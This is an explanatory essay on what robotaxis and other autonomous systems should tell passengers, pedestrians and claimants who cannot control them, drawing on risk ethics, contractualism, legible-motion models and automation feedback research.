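# What AI systems should tell affected people who cannot intervene

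## People affected by an autonomous system they cannot control

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, or robotaxis, and software that ranks patients by urgency or decides benefit claims. Some people oversee such a system and can correct it, but many others, such as passengers, pedestrians, patients and claimants, can at most react to what it does. Designers and regulators therefore have to decide what to tell these people about the system, such as what mode it is in, what it has detected, what it will do next, and why. Researchers have studied this question most closely on the road, because robotaxis have no human driver for passengers to ask or pedestrians to make eye contact with.

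In an ordinary case, a robotaxi with one passenger brakes sharply a few metres short of a marked crossing and stays there. The passenger sees an empty crossing and cannot tell whether the car has detected someone, broken down or requested remote help. A pedestrian on the kerb sees a stopped car with nobody at the wheel. She can cross if it has stopped for her, but if it has stopped for another reason, it may start again while she is in front of it. In a distant office, one of the operator's support workers receives a request from the car, along with the view from its cameras. A traffic cone lies against the kerb, and the software cannot determine whether the lane is closed. The worker confirms that it is open, and the car drives on.

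Nobody but the worker knew the reason for the stop or could do anything about it. An overseer has the role of watching the system or answering when it needs help, and can change what it does. A *person without control* has no such role and cannot correct the system, but is affected by it. The passenger is an example, specifically an *end user without an oversight role*, meaning someone who uses a system for their own purposes and whom nobody relies on to catch its errors. A patient who types symptoms into a clinic's automated triage service is another.

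The pedestrian is a *bystander*, a person who cannot control the system and did not choose to use it. Road workers can be bystanders too, since they have not ordered a ride or agreed to any terms of service. On 5 November 2026, three robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt.

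### Driving automation and remote assistance

Engineers sort driving automation into levels. For people in and around the car, the levels differ mainly in who has to watch the road. At Level 2, called driver assistance, the car can steer and control its speed, but a human driver supervises throughout. About half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had such features, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). The most advanced versions let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but drivers must still be ready to take over at once.

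From Level 3 upwards, the car has an *automated driving system* (ADS), hardware and software that do all of the driving while engaged, so nobody has to watch the road. At Level 3, a driver must still be available to take over. Drive Pilot, which Mercedes-Benz introduced in 2021, worked on some German and American motorways in dense traffic and good weather, at up to 95 km/h. Its drivers could look away from the road but had to be ready to take over with ten seconds' warning. The IEA notes that Mercedes-Benz dropped the system from its latest model update in early 2026, in favour of Level 2 technology that works in more places.

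Robotaxis are Level 4 systems, which need no driver on call as long as they stay within set limits, such as one city's streets. The driver of a Level 2 car must oversee the system, while someone in a robotaxi is a passenger, even in the front seat. A pedestrian cannot control either car, but the Level 2 car has a driver who is responsible for noticing her.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes robotaxis that keep meeting situations they have not been prepared for. Remote staff step in for some of these. *Remote assistance* usually means that a worker answers a question or suggests a way around an obstacle while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps steering and braking, whereas in remote driving a human steers the car from a distance. A worker who only gives advice can get a stopped car moving again but cannot brake for a child who runs into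 the road.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. That ratio overstates how often passengers experience a stop, because many stops presumably happen while the car is empty. The rate was 4.9 stops per thousand miles. If stops are spread evenly over empty and occupied miles, a passenger on a ride of average length, 4.25 miles, will experience one about once in fifty rides, so a regular commuter would experience several a year.

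Robotaxis are now routine in some cities and absent from most. Waymo operated in 15 American cities in late October 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In November the company reported more than half a million rides a week (Nusca 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*), up from more than 400,000 in February (Waymo 2026). The forecasting site FutureSearch points out that the company's headline number has barely changed since late March, so it is a poor guide to recent growth. Waymo's filings with California's regulator are more exact. Hubbard finds in them 4.08 million rides in the state in the third quarter and a record pace of about 357,000 a week in September. Waymo's service now runs only on surface streets, because California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere.

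The other large market is China. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had a presence in 30 cities by October, including places such as London where it is only testing. Its competitor Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026). The IEA estimates that the global robotaxi fleet more than doubled during 2025 to 8,000 vehicles in around 20 cities.

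Ride counts leave out most of the people these cars affect. According to Hubbard, 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard. On those miles, everyone exposed to the cars was outside them.

### Who counts as unable to intervene

Someone walking past a robotaxi easily fits the definition of a person without control. A passenger whose car has a "pull over" button is a harder case, because pressing the button changes what the car does. But the passenger can only ask for the trip to end, while the ADS picks the stopping place and does the braking and steering. A passenger who notices that the car is heading for a closed lane can try to cut the ride short but cannot steer around the barrier.

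Nobody relies on a robotaxi passenger to notice problems. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes how Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on the way home from a birthday party and woke to Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK. Unlike a Level 2 driver, who has to supervise the car, Kasendar was not neglecting a task by sleeping.

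It seems best, then, to judge whether someone has control separately for each decision. The passenger has some control over whether the ride continues but none over how the car drives, so the two call for different information. To use the stop button, a passenger has to know that it exists, what it does and roughly how long the car will take to stop. Information about the driving can help the passenger understand what the car is doing, but not change it.

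Passengers' sense of control is a poor guide to whether they can intervene. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (Deng and He, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 people who had recently used robotaxis in Chinese cities. Some riders reported a sense of agency, including a feeling of operational control, while others were anxious because they had less control than in an ordinary car. Riders were also unsure what they should do in an emergency. The sample was small and included nobody older than 29, so it cannot show how common each reaction is. It does show that a rider can feel in charge of a car and still not know how to respond when something goes wrong. Passengers can hardly use a button to correct the car if they cannot find it or do not understand it.

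The pedestrian at the crossing can step back, but this does not change the car's behaviour. She might also make the car brake by stepping out in front of it, since an ADS should stop for people in the road. This would not give her control of the car, because she would be relying on its sensors to detect her and on it having room to stop.

People who cannot control an autonomous system can often still control what they do themselves. They can wait, cross, move away or decline to get in. A pedestrian can use the information that a car is about to move if it reaches her before she steps off the kerb. Deng and He describe an earlier *Wizard-of-Oz study* by Lim and colleagues, an experiment in which a hidden human operates a machine that participants believe is autonomous. The nine participants expected a screen with the essentials of the trip and the car's status. They also expected an easy way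 to get out in an emergency, which would give them control over whether they stayed in the car but not over the car itself.

A passenger who can call the support line but cannot change the route has a third kind of power, which is influence over someone who does have a role. How useful this is depends on what the support agent can do, and how fast. The caller gains no control if the agent can only apologise, but has something close to a stop button, with a delay, if the agent can stop the car on request.

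Delay also explains why the line between people who can and cannot intervene falls differently outside traffic. "Cannot intervene" is best read as being unable to change what the system does before the harm is done. A claimant who can appeal to an official with the power to overturn a machine's decision has a means of correction, even if it takes months. That is sometimes soon enough, because a wrongly refused payment can be made later with arrears, whereas a correction after a collision cannot undo the harm. The same claimant may be able to recover the payment but not prevent an eviction that happens during the appeal.

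People with authority over an autonomous system may also lack the means to exercise it. On 6 November a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to Popa. The officers had the right to direct every driver on that road, but their usual method depends on the driver understanding what a line of slow patrol cars means, and it gave them little control over the Waymo at that moment. State officials do have power over the company, as the freeway ban showed, but it takes days or weeks to have an effect.

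### Six kinds of message

The passenger and the pedestrian at the crossing could receive several different messages about the same stop. The table lists six kinds, with an example of each and when it would mislead.

| Message | Example at the crossing | When it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| *Status cue*: what mode the system is in | A turquoise lamp shows that the ADS is driving | A human is driving |
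| *Perception cue*: that the system has detected a particular person or object | A light on the car's flank follows the pedestrian as she moves | The sensors have picked up the man behind her |
| *Intention cue*: what the system will do next | A roof display shows that the car will stay stopped | The car moves off |
| *Instruction*: what the person should do | A sign on the car reads "walk" | A cyclist is coming up in the next lane |
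| *Explanation*: why the system did or is doing something | The passenger's screen reads "Stopped: possible lane closure" | The car stopped for another reason |
| *Reassurance*: a message meant to lower worry, with or without information about the system's state | A voice tells the passenger that everything is fine | Something is wrong, or nobody has checked |

The sender can be more certain of some of these messages than others. An ADS can report with near certainty whether it is engaged. It can also report its plan, though the plan may change a second later. Whether it is safe to walk depends partly on other road users, whom the car cannot control, so an operator that tells a pedestrian to cross is vouching for them as well as for its own vehicle. A reassurance can avoid this problem by being too vague for any event to prove it false, but then it gives the listener nothing to act on.

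People can also misread a signal. A pedestrian who sees a turquoise lamp may conclude that the car has detected her, when the lamp means only that the car is driving itself. This would be *overtrust*, relying on a signal more than its reliability warrants.

Cars also give information without any added signal. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reports that pedestrians rely mainly on how a vehicle moves, including whether it slows, stops or edges forward. Trials with drivers hidden from view suggest that this largely holds for driverless cars too. These *implicit cues* do not fully replace a visible driver's eye contact and gestures. Lights, displays and sounds on the outside of the vehicle, together called an *external human-machine interface* (eHMI), are meant to fill this gap. Tran and colleagues analysed 620 publications on eHMIs and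 found growing agreement that any such signal should be a simple visual one that makes the car's intent clear. Researchers still disagree about whether cars need eHMIs at all, and practice varies too. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lamps, Waymo has tried a display in its cars' roof domes, and most driverless cars on Chinese roads appear to have no dedicated outside signal.

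## Arguments that these people are owed information

The disagreement over outside signals is partly about facts, such as whether a display helps anyone cross the road, and partly about obligation. A passenger may find a screen useful, as she would a charging socket, and have no complaint if the car lacks one. The claim that an operator *owes* her information is stronger, because it means that the operator wrongs her by withholding it. Three arguments support this claim, based on the risk that a system imposes, the respect due to people whose lives its decisions shape, and the cues that human drivers used to give.

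### The risk argument

1. An operator that puts driverless cars on a street exposes the people there to a risk of injury.
2. Many of these people have not agreed to the risk and cannot control the cars.
3. Whoever exposes people to a risk on these terms owes them the means to protect themselves, if it can provide them at a reasonable cost.
4. Information about what a car is doing is one of those means.
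5. The operator therefore owes them that information.

Even a very safe car has some chance of hitting someone, so the first premise is true of every robotaxi now on the road. A particular pedestrian could still have a complaint even if robotaxis lower the total risk by crashing less often than human drivers. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects to adding up risks and benefits across a whole population, because a large enough gain for some people can then justify any danger to others. His example is a polluting factory that benefits a whole country while the health risks fall on the people living near it.

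The lack of consent matters less than it may seem. If imposing a risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, any resident could veto all driving in her town, and the result would be what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". Hansson proposes instead that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be put at risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. The difficulty is then deciding what can override it.

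Hansson's final rule is that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. An earlier candidate would allow a risk only if it brought the exposed person a greater benefit, but this would stop nearly all traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from most strangers' trips. Motorists can justify the risks they impose on one another as an exchange, in which each accepts the others' driving in return for being free to drive. Hansson extends this idea to exchanges of different kinds of risk and benefit. The fairness condition rules out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off for it.

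Robotaxis fit this rule less easily than ordinary cars do. A pedestrian who never rides in one imposes no comparable risk on the company, and the cars often drive with nobody aboard. She may still benefit, for instance if the cars replace worse drivers on her street. In *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller find that advocates of the technology tend to focus on the safety of the people inside, sometimes to the exclusion of those outside. But even if the arrangement is unfair to her, it does not follow that the operator should make up for it with information, since lower speeds or compensation might do as well.

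The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism helps close this gap. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes Scanlon's case of a city that has to remove hazardous waste from near people's homes. The removal will release enough chemicals to damage the lungs of anyone directly exposed, but leaving the waste would be much more dangerous. The officials may go ahead if they take all reasonable precautions and warn people to stay indoors. Scanlon argues that people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on how they respond, and a warning gives them the chance to respond.

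By the same reasoning, a pedestrian probably cannot reject every principle that permits robotaxis, since her objection would also rule out ordinary cars. She can more easily reject a principle that lets an operator omit a cheap, effective signal. The strength of her complaint depends on when she makes it. Before any accident (*ex ante*), the signal lowers her chance of being killed very slightly, but after an accident (*ex post*), it might have saved her life. Scanlon at first favoured the later standpoint, but he and most other contractualists now give weight to the earlier one. From the earlier standpoint, premise 3 is plausible for cheap measures but doubtful for expensive ones.

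Critics of Scanlon have devised a variant of the waste case in which some people treat warnings and barriers as an invitation to come and look, so fewer people would be hurt if the officials removed the waste in secret. It still seems that the officials should warn the public. Kumar, a defender of contractualism, explains this by saying that everyone has reason to object to officials who hide important information because they think the public cannot handle it. If that is right, an operator cannot justify silence just by showing that it leads to slightly fewer injuries.

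However, the people hurt under the open policy had heard a warning and ignored it, whereas a pedestrian who steps out because she thinks a lamp means the car has seen her is relying on the signal. The case supports signals that help people keep out of danger much better than it supports signals that lead them to step into the road.

The city's warning also shows when premise 4 holds. It protected people because they were safe indoors and had time to get there. Likewise, a warning that a stopped car is about to move must reach a pedestrian while she is still on the kerb.

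### The respect argument

1. People have a weighty interest in being able to plan around the decisions that shape their lives, to contest mistaken ones and to have a say in the rules.
2. They can do this only if they know the rules and the reasons for them.
3. An institution that people cannot realistically avoid must protect this interest, if the cost is tolerable.
4. Such an institution therefore owes people an explanation of how it decides, including when it uses a machine to do so.

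Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* makes this argument and calls the abilities in the first premise *informed self-advocacy*. One of its examples is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to score its schoolteachers. The city used the scores to help decide whom to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the scores. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify a measure it could not explain.

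People may be able to defend themselves with a piece of evidence rather than a full explanation. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on the score. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a father who is a lawyer, and would not know that the score pointed to unfair treatment unless someone told them why the employers thought the test was relevant.

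The explanation can be fairly general. An Australian government algorithm looked for welfare fraud by spreading each claimant's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. It sent mistaken debt notices to many people with seasonal or irregular work, who had earned little or nothing in the fortnights when they claimed. After public campaigns made the method known, claimants could correct mistakes without learning how the algorithm had processed their own files.

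In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can provide what people want from explanations, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Vredenburgh's view leaves some room for this worry, because it requires decision-makers to provide a high-level description of the rules and free expert help for people who cannot follow it, but not to trace each computation. Where the stakes are high and the system distributes harms or entitlements, the view rules out procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply. Outcome checks seem to work better as a supplement to explanations than as a replacement for them. An audit may find that an agency wrongly refuses one claim in twenty, but a claimant still needs to know whether hers is among them.

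The third premise limits the argument more than its name suggests. Vredenburgh applies it to hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, and exempts low-stakes decisions. A benefits office clearly qualifies. A clinic's triage service probably does too, if the patient has nowhere else to go. A robotaxi ride usually does not, because the passenger could have taken a bus and a strange detour delays her by a few minutes.

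The pedestrian is a harder case. She cannot avoid the streets, so she is closer to the claimant than the passenger is, but a car that makes her wait has not made a ruling she could appeal. The driving policy of the whole fleet affects her more as a rule would, for example by setting how much room the cars leave for cyclists or how readily they yield where there is no marked crossing. A company can change such a policy for thousands of cars at once. According to MINT Lab's summary of *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar argues that governing power must be of a kind that people can widely know about and challenge. Whether a driving policy amounts to governing power is debatable. If it does, a sign on the car's roof is not enough, and the company should publish the policy and answer complaints about it.

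### The substitution argument

1. Human drivers give cues, such as a look or a wave, that other road users rely on for their safety.
2. A car without a driver does not give these cues.
3. Whoever removes something that others rely on for their safety must replace it.
4. The operator of a driverless car must therefore replace the driver's cues.

The charity Cycling UK argues in *What needs to be done to make sure that autonomous vehicles don't put cyclists and pedestrians at risk?* that cyclists, who learn in training to negotiate for space by making eye contact with drivers and using hand signals, will need a safe and convenient alternative if this stops working. De Winter and Dodou's *External human–machine interfaces* surveys the arguments for and against displays on the outside of automated vehicles. One argument in favour is that the displays are vital because they fill the "social interaction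 void" that these vehicles create.

How often drivers gave such cues is a question for the research on intention cues. Their absence may leave a gap only in certain situations. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that pedestrians tend to look for explicit cues from drivers when a vehicle's movement is ambiguous, as in slow traffic.

The third premise is too broad if it covers everything that people have come to rely on. A shop that closes does not have to replace the light its window cast on the pavement, even if people felt safer walking there, because the light was only a favour to them. But a landlord who removes the handrail from a steep staircase has to put up another, because people still use the stairs. An operator that takes the driver out of a car and keeps the car on the road is more like the landlord.

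Even so, it only has to replace what the cue did. If a car's early braking shows that it will yield as clearly as a driver's wave would, pedestrians have lost nothing that matters to this argument. An extra display may even do harm in such cases. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) reports that messages can confuse pedestrians when the vehicle's movement is enough for a safe decision. The argument also doesn't support giving people much more information than they had. A wave was never a guarantee, and pedestrians often couldn't see the driver at night.

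The duty may also expire. A cyclist who learned to check where drivers are looking can't do that with a driverless car, but a child who grows up among driverless cars will never have relied on it. If she has a claim to be told what the cars will do, it probably has to rest on the risk they impose on her.

Passengers have a clearer claim under this argument than pedestrians do. Someone in an ordinary taxi can ask the driver why they have stopped. Passengers lose that option when there is no driver, regardless of whether eye contact matters to pedestrians at crossings.

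### A flawless but silent car

Suppose a company builds a car that will never hit anyone. It yields whenever it should, but it has no outside lamps or displays, and it brakes so late and so hard that nobody can tell from its movement that it will stop. According to one objection, people are owed nothing further once a system is safe enough, as this car is.

The risk argument as stated leads to the same conclusion, since the car exposes nobody to injury. But pedestrians do not know that the car is flawless. They will wait at crossings where they have the right of way, or step out and watch a car come at them until it stops a metre short. They have lost some of their use of the street, which the company could restore by having the car brake earlier. A complaint about fear and lost freedom is weaker than one about a risk of death, but it still seems real.

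The company could instead prove to everyone that its car never hits people, so that they could cross in front of it without looking. But that proof is itself information, so people would still need to be told something even if the car were flawless, though it might be about the car's general reliability rather than what it will do at each crossing.

Real cars are not flawless, so "safe enough" has to mean that the remaining risk is small. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, separates two ways of thinking about risk, one linked to probability and the other to normalcy. Two fleets could injure equally few people, one only in freak events, such as several sensors failing at once, and the other when a cyclist swerves around a pothole at dusk. The probabilities are equal, but cyclists near the second fleet can get hurt on a normal evening, when a signal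 might help them. A low injury rate therefore does not seem to fully answer their claim to information.

The objection is still partly right. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for accidents may delay driverless systems that would substantially reduce risks. Requiring elaborate signals could also delay them. If work on displays kept much safer cars off the road for a year, the people injured in that year would have a stronger complaint than pedestrians who went without a display. Earlier braking or a simple lamp is unlikely to cause such a delay.

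### A lift with no indicator

Bus passengers are rarely told why the bus has stopped, and people in a lift aren't told what the motor is doing. If they have no complaint, it is hard to see why a robotaxi passenger would.

A well-maintained lift that always arrives might have no floor numbers, no arrows and no light behind the button. People would sometimes go down when they wanted to go up, which would lose them a minute and put them in no danger. They could fairly call the lift badly designed, but it would be odd to say that the building's owner had wronged them.

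If a lift stops between floors, the people inside cannot tell whether their alarm has reached anyone or whether the lift is about to move again. They may force the doors and try to climb out, which could easily be more dangerous than waiting. The owner then seems to wrong them by staying silent, and could largely put this right by telling them that a technician will be there in twenty minutes, provided that is true.

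The comparison therefore only partly supports the objection. It suggests that operators do not owe passengers a running commentary on a normal trip, but it does not settle what they owe when a trip goes wrong. Buses are also a poor match for robotaxis, because a bus has a driver whom passengers can watch and question.

Information can be useful to people who cannot fix a problem, because it can help them decide what else to do. People trapped in a lift cannot repair it, but they can sit down and leave the doors alone, or phone whoever is expecting them. Similarly, a passenger in a stalled robotaxi has to decide whether to stay in her seat or get out into traffic.

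The critic is right about cases where people can do nothing useful with the information. A screen that announced an unavoidable collision half a second ahead would protect nobody. Explanations can be useless for the same reason. Vredenburgh concedes that a claimant cannot use an explanation to overturn a refusal of benefits if there is no appeals process, but adds that an appeals process is equally useless to people who do not know whether they should appeal. So if an agency's explanations are useless because claimants cannot appeal, the remedy may be to set up an appeals process. Some patients want to hear a diagnosis of an untreatable condition, which suggests that people value knowing for its own sake, but it would be hard to justify a duty to fit displays to cars on that basis alone.

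### Who carries the burden of safety

A pedestrian who gets a signal may also get a new duty to look out for it. If a robotaxi's display shows that the car is about to move and she walks out anyway, the operator can say the collision was her fault. The signal could also put her in danger. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* cites concerns that pedestrians may rely on a display and neglect other safety cues, as well as concerns about operators' liability for telling pedestrians to cross. According to *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, overly directive messages may prompt people to cross before it is safe.

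Scanlon's theory makes this objection harder to dismiss because it implies that people who had a good enough opportunity to avoid a burden may have to bear it, even if they never made a conscious choice. For example, someone who forgets to collect theatre tickets in time is responsible for missing the play. Similarly, an operator might claim that it owes an injured pedestrian nothing because the display gave her the opportunity to stay out of the way.

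The hazardous waste case suggests a reply, because the officials had taken all reasonable precautions and every alternative was worse. They would not have been justified in digging carelessly and relying on leaflets to keep people safe. Likewise, an operator has to make its cars as safe as it reasonably can for people who miss the signal before it can cite the signal in its own defence. One way to check is to ask whether the car would still be acceptable on the street if the display were broken. If so, the display adds to people's protection, but if not, the operator has passed part of its own job to pedestrians, some of whom are small children or cannot see. That would also fail Hansson's test of fairness, because people who may gain little from the cars would be doing extra work to make them safe.

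A pedestrian in front of a silent, stationary car still has to guess what it will do, so leaving the signal out does not remove the burden. The objection is a reason for operators to choose signals that people can safely ignore, and it is strongest against signals that direct people into the road.

### What each argument would require

If the risk argument is sound, it applies first to bystanders, who must get the information while they can still keep clear. The clearest example is an intention cue that a stopped car is about to move. A status cue, which shows that a machine is driving, qualifies only if it would lead people to behave more safely, although some hold that machines should identify themselves for other reasons. Passengers would have a claim to know how to stop the ride and when it is safe to get out. People would have a claim to an explanation of the car's behavior only where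 it helps them stay safe.

The respect argument applies most clearly to the claimant and, in many cases, the triage patient. They should get the rules, the reasons for them and a way to appeal, with someone to help them do so. These can come before or after the decision, as long as people have time to plan or appeal. For road users, the argument supports at most a published driving policy and a complaints process, with hardly any signalling on the vehicle itself.

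Under the substitution argument, the car should provide the information that the driver used to provide. For pedestrians and cyclists, it would need to signal what it is about to do in ambiguous situations where they would have looked to the driver, unless its movement already makes this clear. For passengers, it would need to answer questions.

In the case of the robotaxi that stopped short of a crossing because of a traffic cone, the risk argument implies that the pedestrian should be told whether the car will stay where it is, and the passenger whether she should remain inside. Neither needs to know about the cone to stay safe, and a short delay is too minor for the respect argument to apply. But a taxi driver would have told the passenger that the lane might be closed, so the substitution argument implies that the operator owes her that explanation too. The same driver might have waved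 the pedestrian across, but a literal replacement for the wave would be a sign that reads "walk", the kind of signal that the risk argument gives most reason to avoid.

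## How people read a machine: legible motion and automation feedback

If an operator has to replace a driver's wave only where the car's movement is unclear to people, it needs a way to judge that clarity. Robotics researchers have one, based on a model of how an observer infers a machine's goal. Other researchers, who first studied aircraft cockpits and control rooms, have asked what a machine should report about itself. They mostly assumed that the person receiving the report had a job to do, so their advice may not suit passengers and pedestrians, who have no control over the car.

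### Predictable and legible motion

A robot's motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and *legible* if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Suppose a robot's hand reaches for one of two objects that stand close together on a table. A straight reach is predictable but not very legible, because the first half of it would serve for either object. If the hand swings out to the side, away from the other object, an observer can tell much sooner where it is going.

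Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) set out these definitions in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, building on a 2013 paper they wrote with Kenton Lee. They compare the difference to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly for others, but we don't expect to find that careful handwriting in a diary.

The observer reasons in opposite directions in the two cases. Predictability depends on how probable a path is, given the goal. Legibility depends on how probable a goal is, given the path so far. Bayes' rule connects them, because the probability of a goal given the path is proportional to the probability of the path given the goal, multiplied by how likely the goal seemed beforehand. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects efficient motion, so a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises. For a reaching hand, the cost might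 simply be the length of the path. If the cheapest route to each goal stands in for all possible routes, the observer's belief is:

P(G | path from S to Q) = P(G) × exp[V(S, G) − V(Q, G)] ÷ Z

S is the machine's starting point, Q is its current position and G is a possible goal. P(G) is the observer's belief in that goal before the movement began. V(S, G) is the lowest cost of getting from S to G, and V(Q, G) is the lowest cost from Q to G. The exponential function, exp, turns costs into relative probabilities. Z is the sum of the same expression over all possible goals, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer therefore finds a goal more believable when the movement so far has lowered the cost of reaching it.

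The legibility score is the observer's average belief in the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

Legibility = ∫ P(G | path up to t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

Here G is the true goal, t is the time since the movement began and T is its total duration. The weight T − t is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end. A machine would score 1 only if an observer were certain of its goal from the first instant.

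### A car that brakes early or late

The same method works for a car approaching a crossing, where a pedestrian wants to know whether it will stop at the line or drive through. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The car is 40 m from the line and travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the pedestrian thinks the car is equally likely to yield or pass. The penalty for yielding is the steady braking, in m/s², that the car would need to stop at the line from where it is. The penalty for passing is half a point for every m/s the car has lost and would have to regain. In one version, the car brakes evenly from the start at 1.25 m/s² and stops at the line after eight seconds. In the other, it holds its speed for three seconds, then brakes at 5 m/s² and stops at the line five seconds after the start.

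After two seconds, the late-braking car is 20 m from the line and still doing 10 m/s. It would now need to brake at 2.5 m/s² to stop, so the penalty for yielding has risen by 1.25 points, while the penalty for passing is still zero. The odds that it will yield are exp(−1.25), or about 0.29 to 1, a probability of 22%. The early-braking car has slowed to 7.5 m/s. Its penalty for yielding is unchanged, but its penalty for passing has risen by 1.25 points, so the odds are 3.5 to 1 in favour of yielding, or 78%.

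| Seconds | Early braking: speed and distance to line | Belief that it will yield | Late braking: speed and distance to line | Belief that it will yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m/s, 40 m | 50% | 10 m/s, 40 m | 50% |
| 1 | 8.8 m/s, 30.6 m | 65% | 10 m/s, 30 m | 40% |
| 2 | 7.5 m/s, 22.5 m | 78% | 10 m/s, 20 m | 22% |
| 3 | 6.3 m/s, 15.6 m | 87% | 10 m/s, 10 m | 2% |
| 4 | 5 m/s, 10 m | 92% | 5 m/s, 2.5 m | 22% |
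| 5 | 3.8 m/s, 5.6 m | 96% | Stopped | Over 99% |
| 6 | 2.5 m/s, 2.5 m | 98% | Stopped | Over 99% |
| 7 | 1.3 m/s, 0.6 m | 99% | Stopped | Over 99% |
| 8 | Stopped | Over 99% | Stopped | Over 99% |

The early-braking car has a legibility score of 0.75 and the late-braking car a score of 0.42, sampled once a second over the eight seconds. Both cars yield, but for three seconds the late one looks less and less likely to. A pedestrian who waits until she is 90% sure the car will yield can step out after three and a half seconds in front of the early car, but only after five in front of the late one. Early braking may even save the passenger time, since the car has to wait for the pedestrian to cross either way.

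Real pedestrians may be harder to convince than this ideal observer. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (Amann, Probst and colleagues, 2025) uses the *time gap*, the car's distance from the pedestrian's crossing point divided by its speed. If the crossing point is at the line, the gap in the example starts at four seconds. It shrinks by one second every second at constant speed, and still shrinks by half a second every second if the car brakes evenly to a stop at the line. A pedestrian who thought four seconds too short will therefore not see a longer gap until the car has stopped.

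The time gap grows only if the car brakes more than twice as hard as it needs to in order to stop in time. At distance d and speed v, an even stop requires braking at v²/2d, while the threshold for a growing gap is v²/d, or 2.5 m/s² in the example. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds, it will be 26 m away and moving at 4 m/s, with a gap of 6.5 seconds. According to the formula that Amann and colleagues use for time gaps, the chance that a pedestrian accepts the gap rises from 23% at four seconds to 86% at 6.5.

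Their formula for the car's behaviour gives a chance of only 15% for even braking and 7% for no braking. These chances apply each time the pedestrian reassesses the car, so the overall chance grows if the braking continues, but she may miss a brief dab on the brakes. The team set the parameters to approximate earlier findings and tested the planner in simulation. The percentages are therefore rough, but they suggest that gentle early braking, though better than late braking, may not be enough to make a car's intention obvious.

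Exaggerating a robot's movements makes its goal clearer only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) tested increasingly exaggerated movements on people with no experience of robots. Too much exaggeration confused them and made them less confident that they knew what the robot intended. A car that slows to a crawl 26 m from a crossing could have the same effect, because the pedestrian might reasonably wonder whether it has broken down.

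A movement that is clear to one person can puzzle another. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) notes that methods for planning legible motion differ in what they assume the observer knows and how she draws inferences from the motion. A cyclist behind the car who cannot see the pedestrian may mistake early braking for a fault or the start of a turn.

### What automation should tell its operators

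In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right without drawing attention to it, until it could no longer compensate. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman uses this case to argue that the trouble with automation is usually a lack of feedback. He imagines a first officer flying by hand, who would probably have remarked that he kept having to correct more and more, and the captain would have started looking for the cause. The autopilot made the same corrections without alerting the crew, which left them no time to find out what was wrong.

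Information can be in plain view and still not work as feedback. In another of Norman's cases, an airliner lost fuel from one side and the autopilot turned the control wheel to keep the wings level. Either pilot could have seen the wheel move, but nobody noticed until the flight engineer commented on a fuel gauge. When Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a flight simulator, the flight engineer missed the wheel's movement again, although he had read the incident report.

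Norman recommends continual feedback that resembles ordinary talk between crew members and is informative without being intrusive. He admits that in 1989 nobody knew how to build this, and that most attempts gave people either too little information or constant, irritating comments. He rejects adding more alarms, because unreliable alarms that each monitor a single instrument cause their own difficulties.

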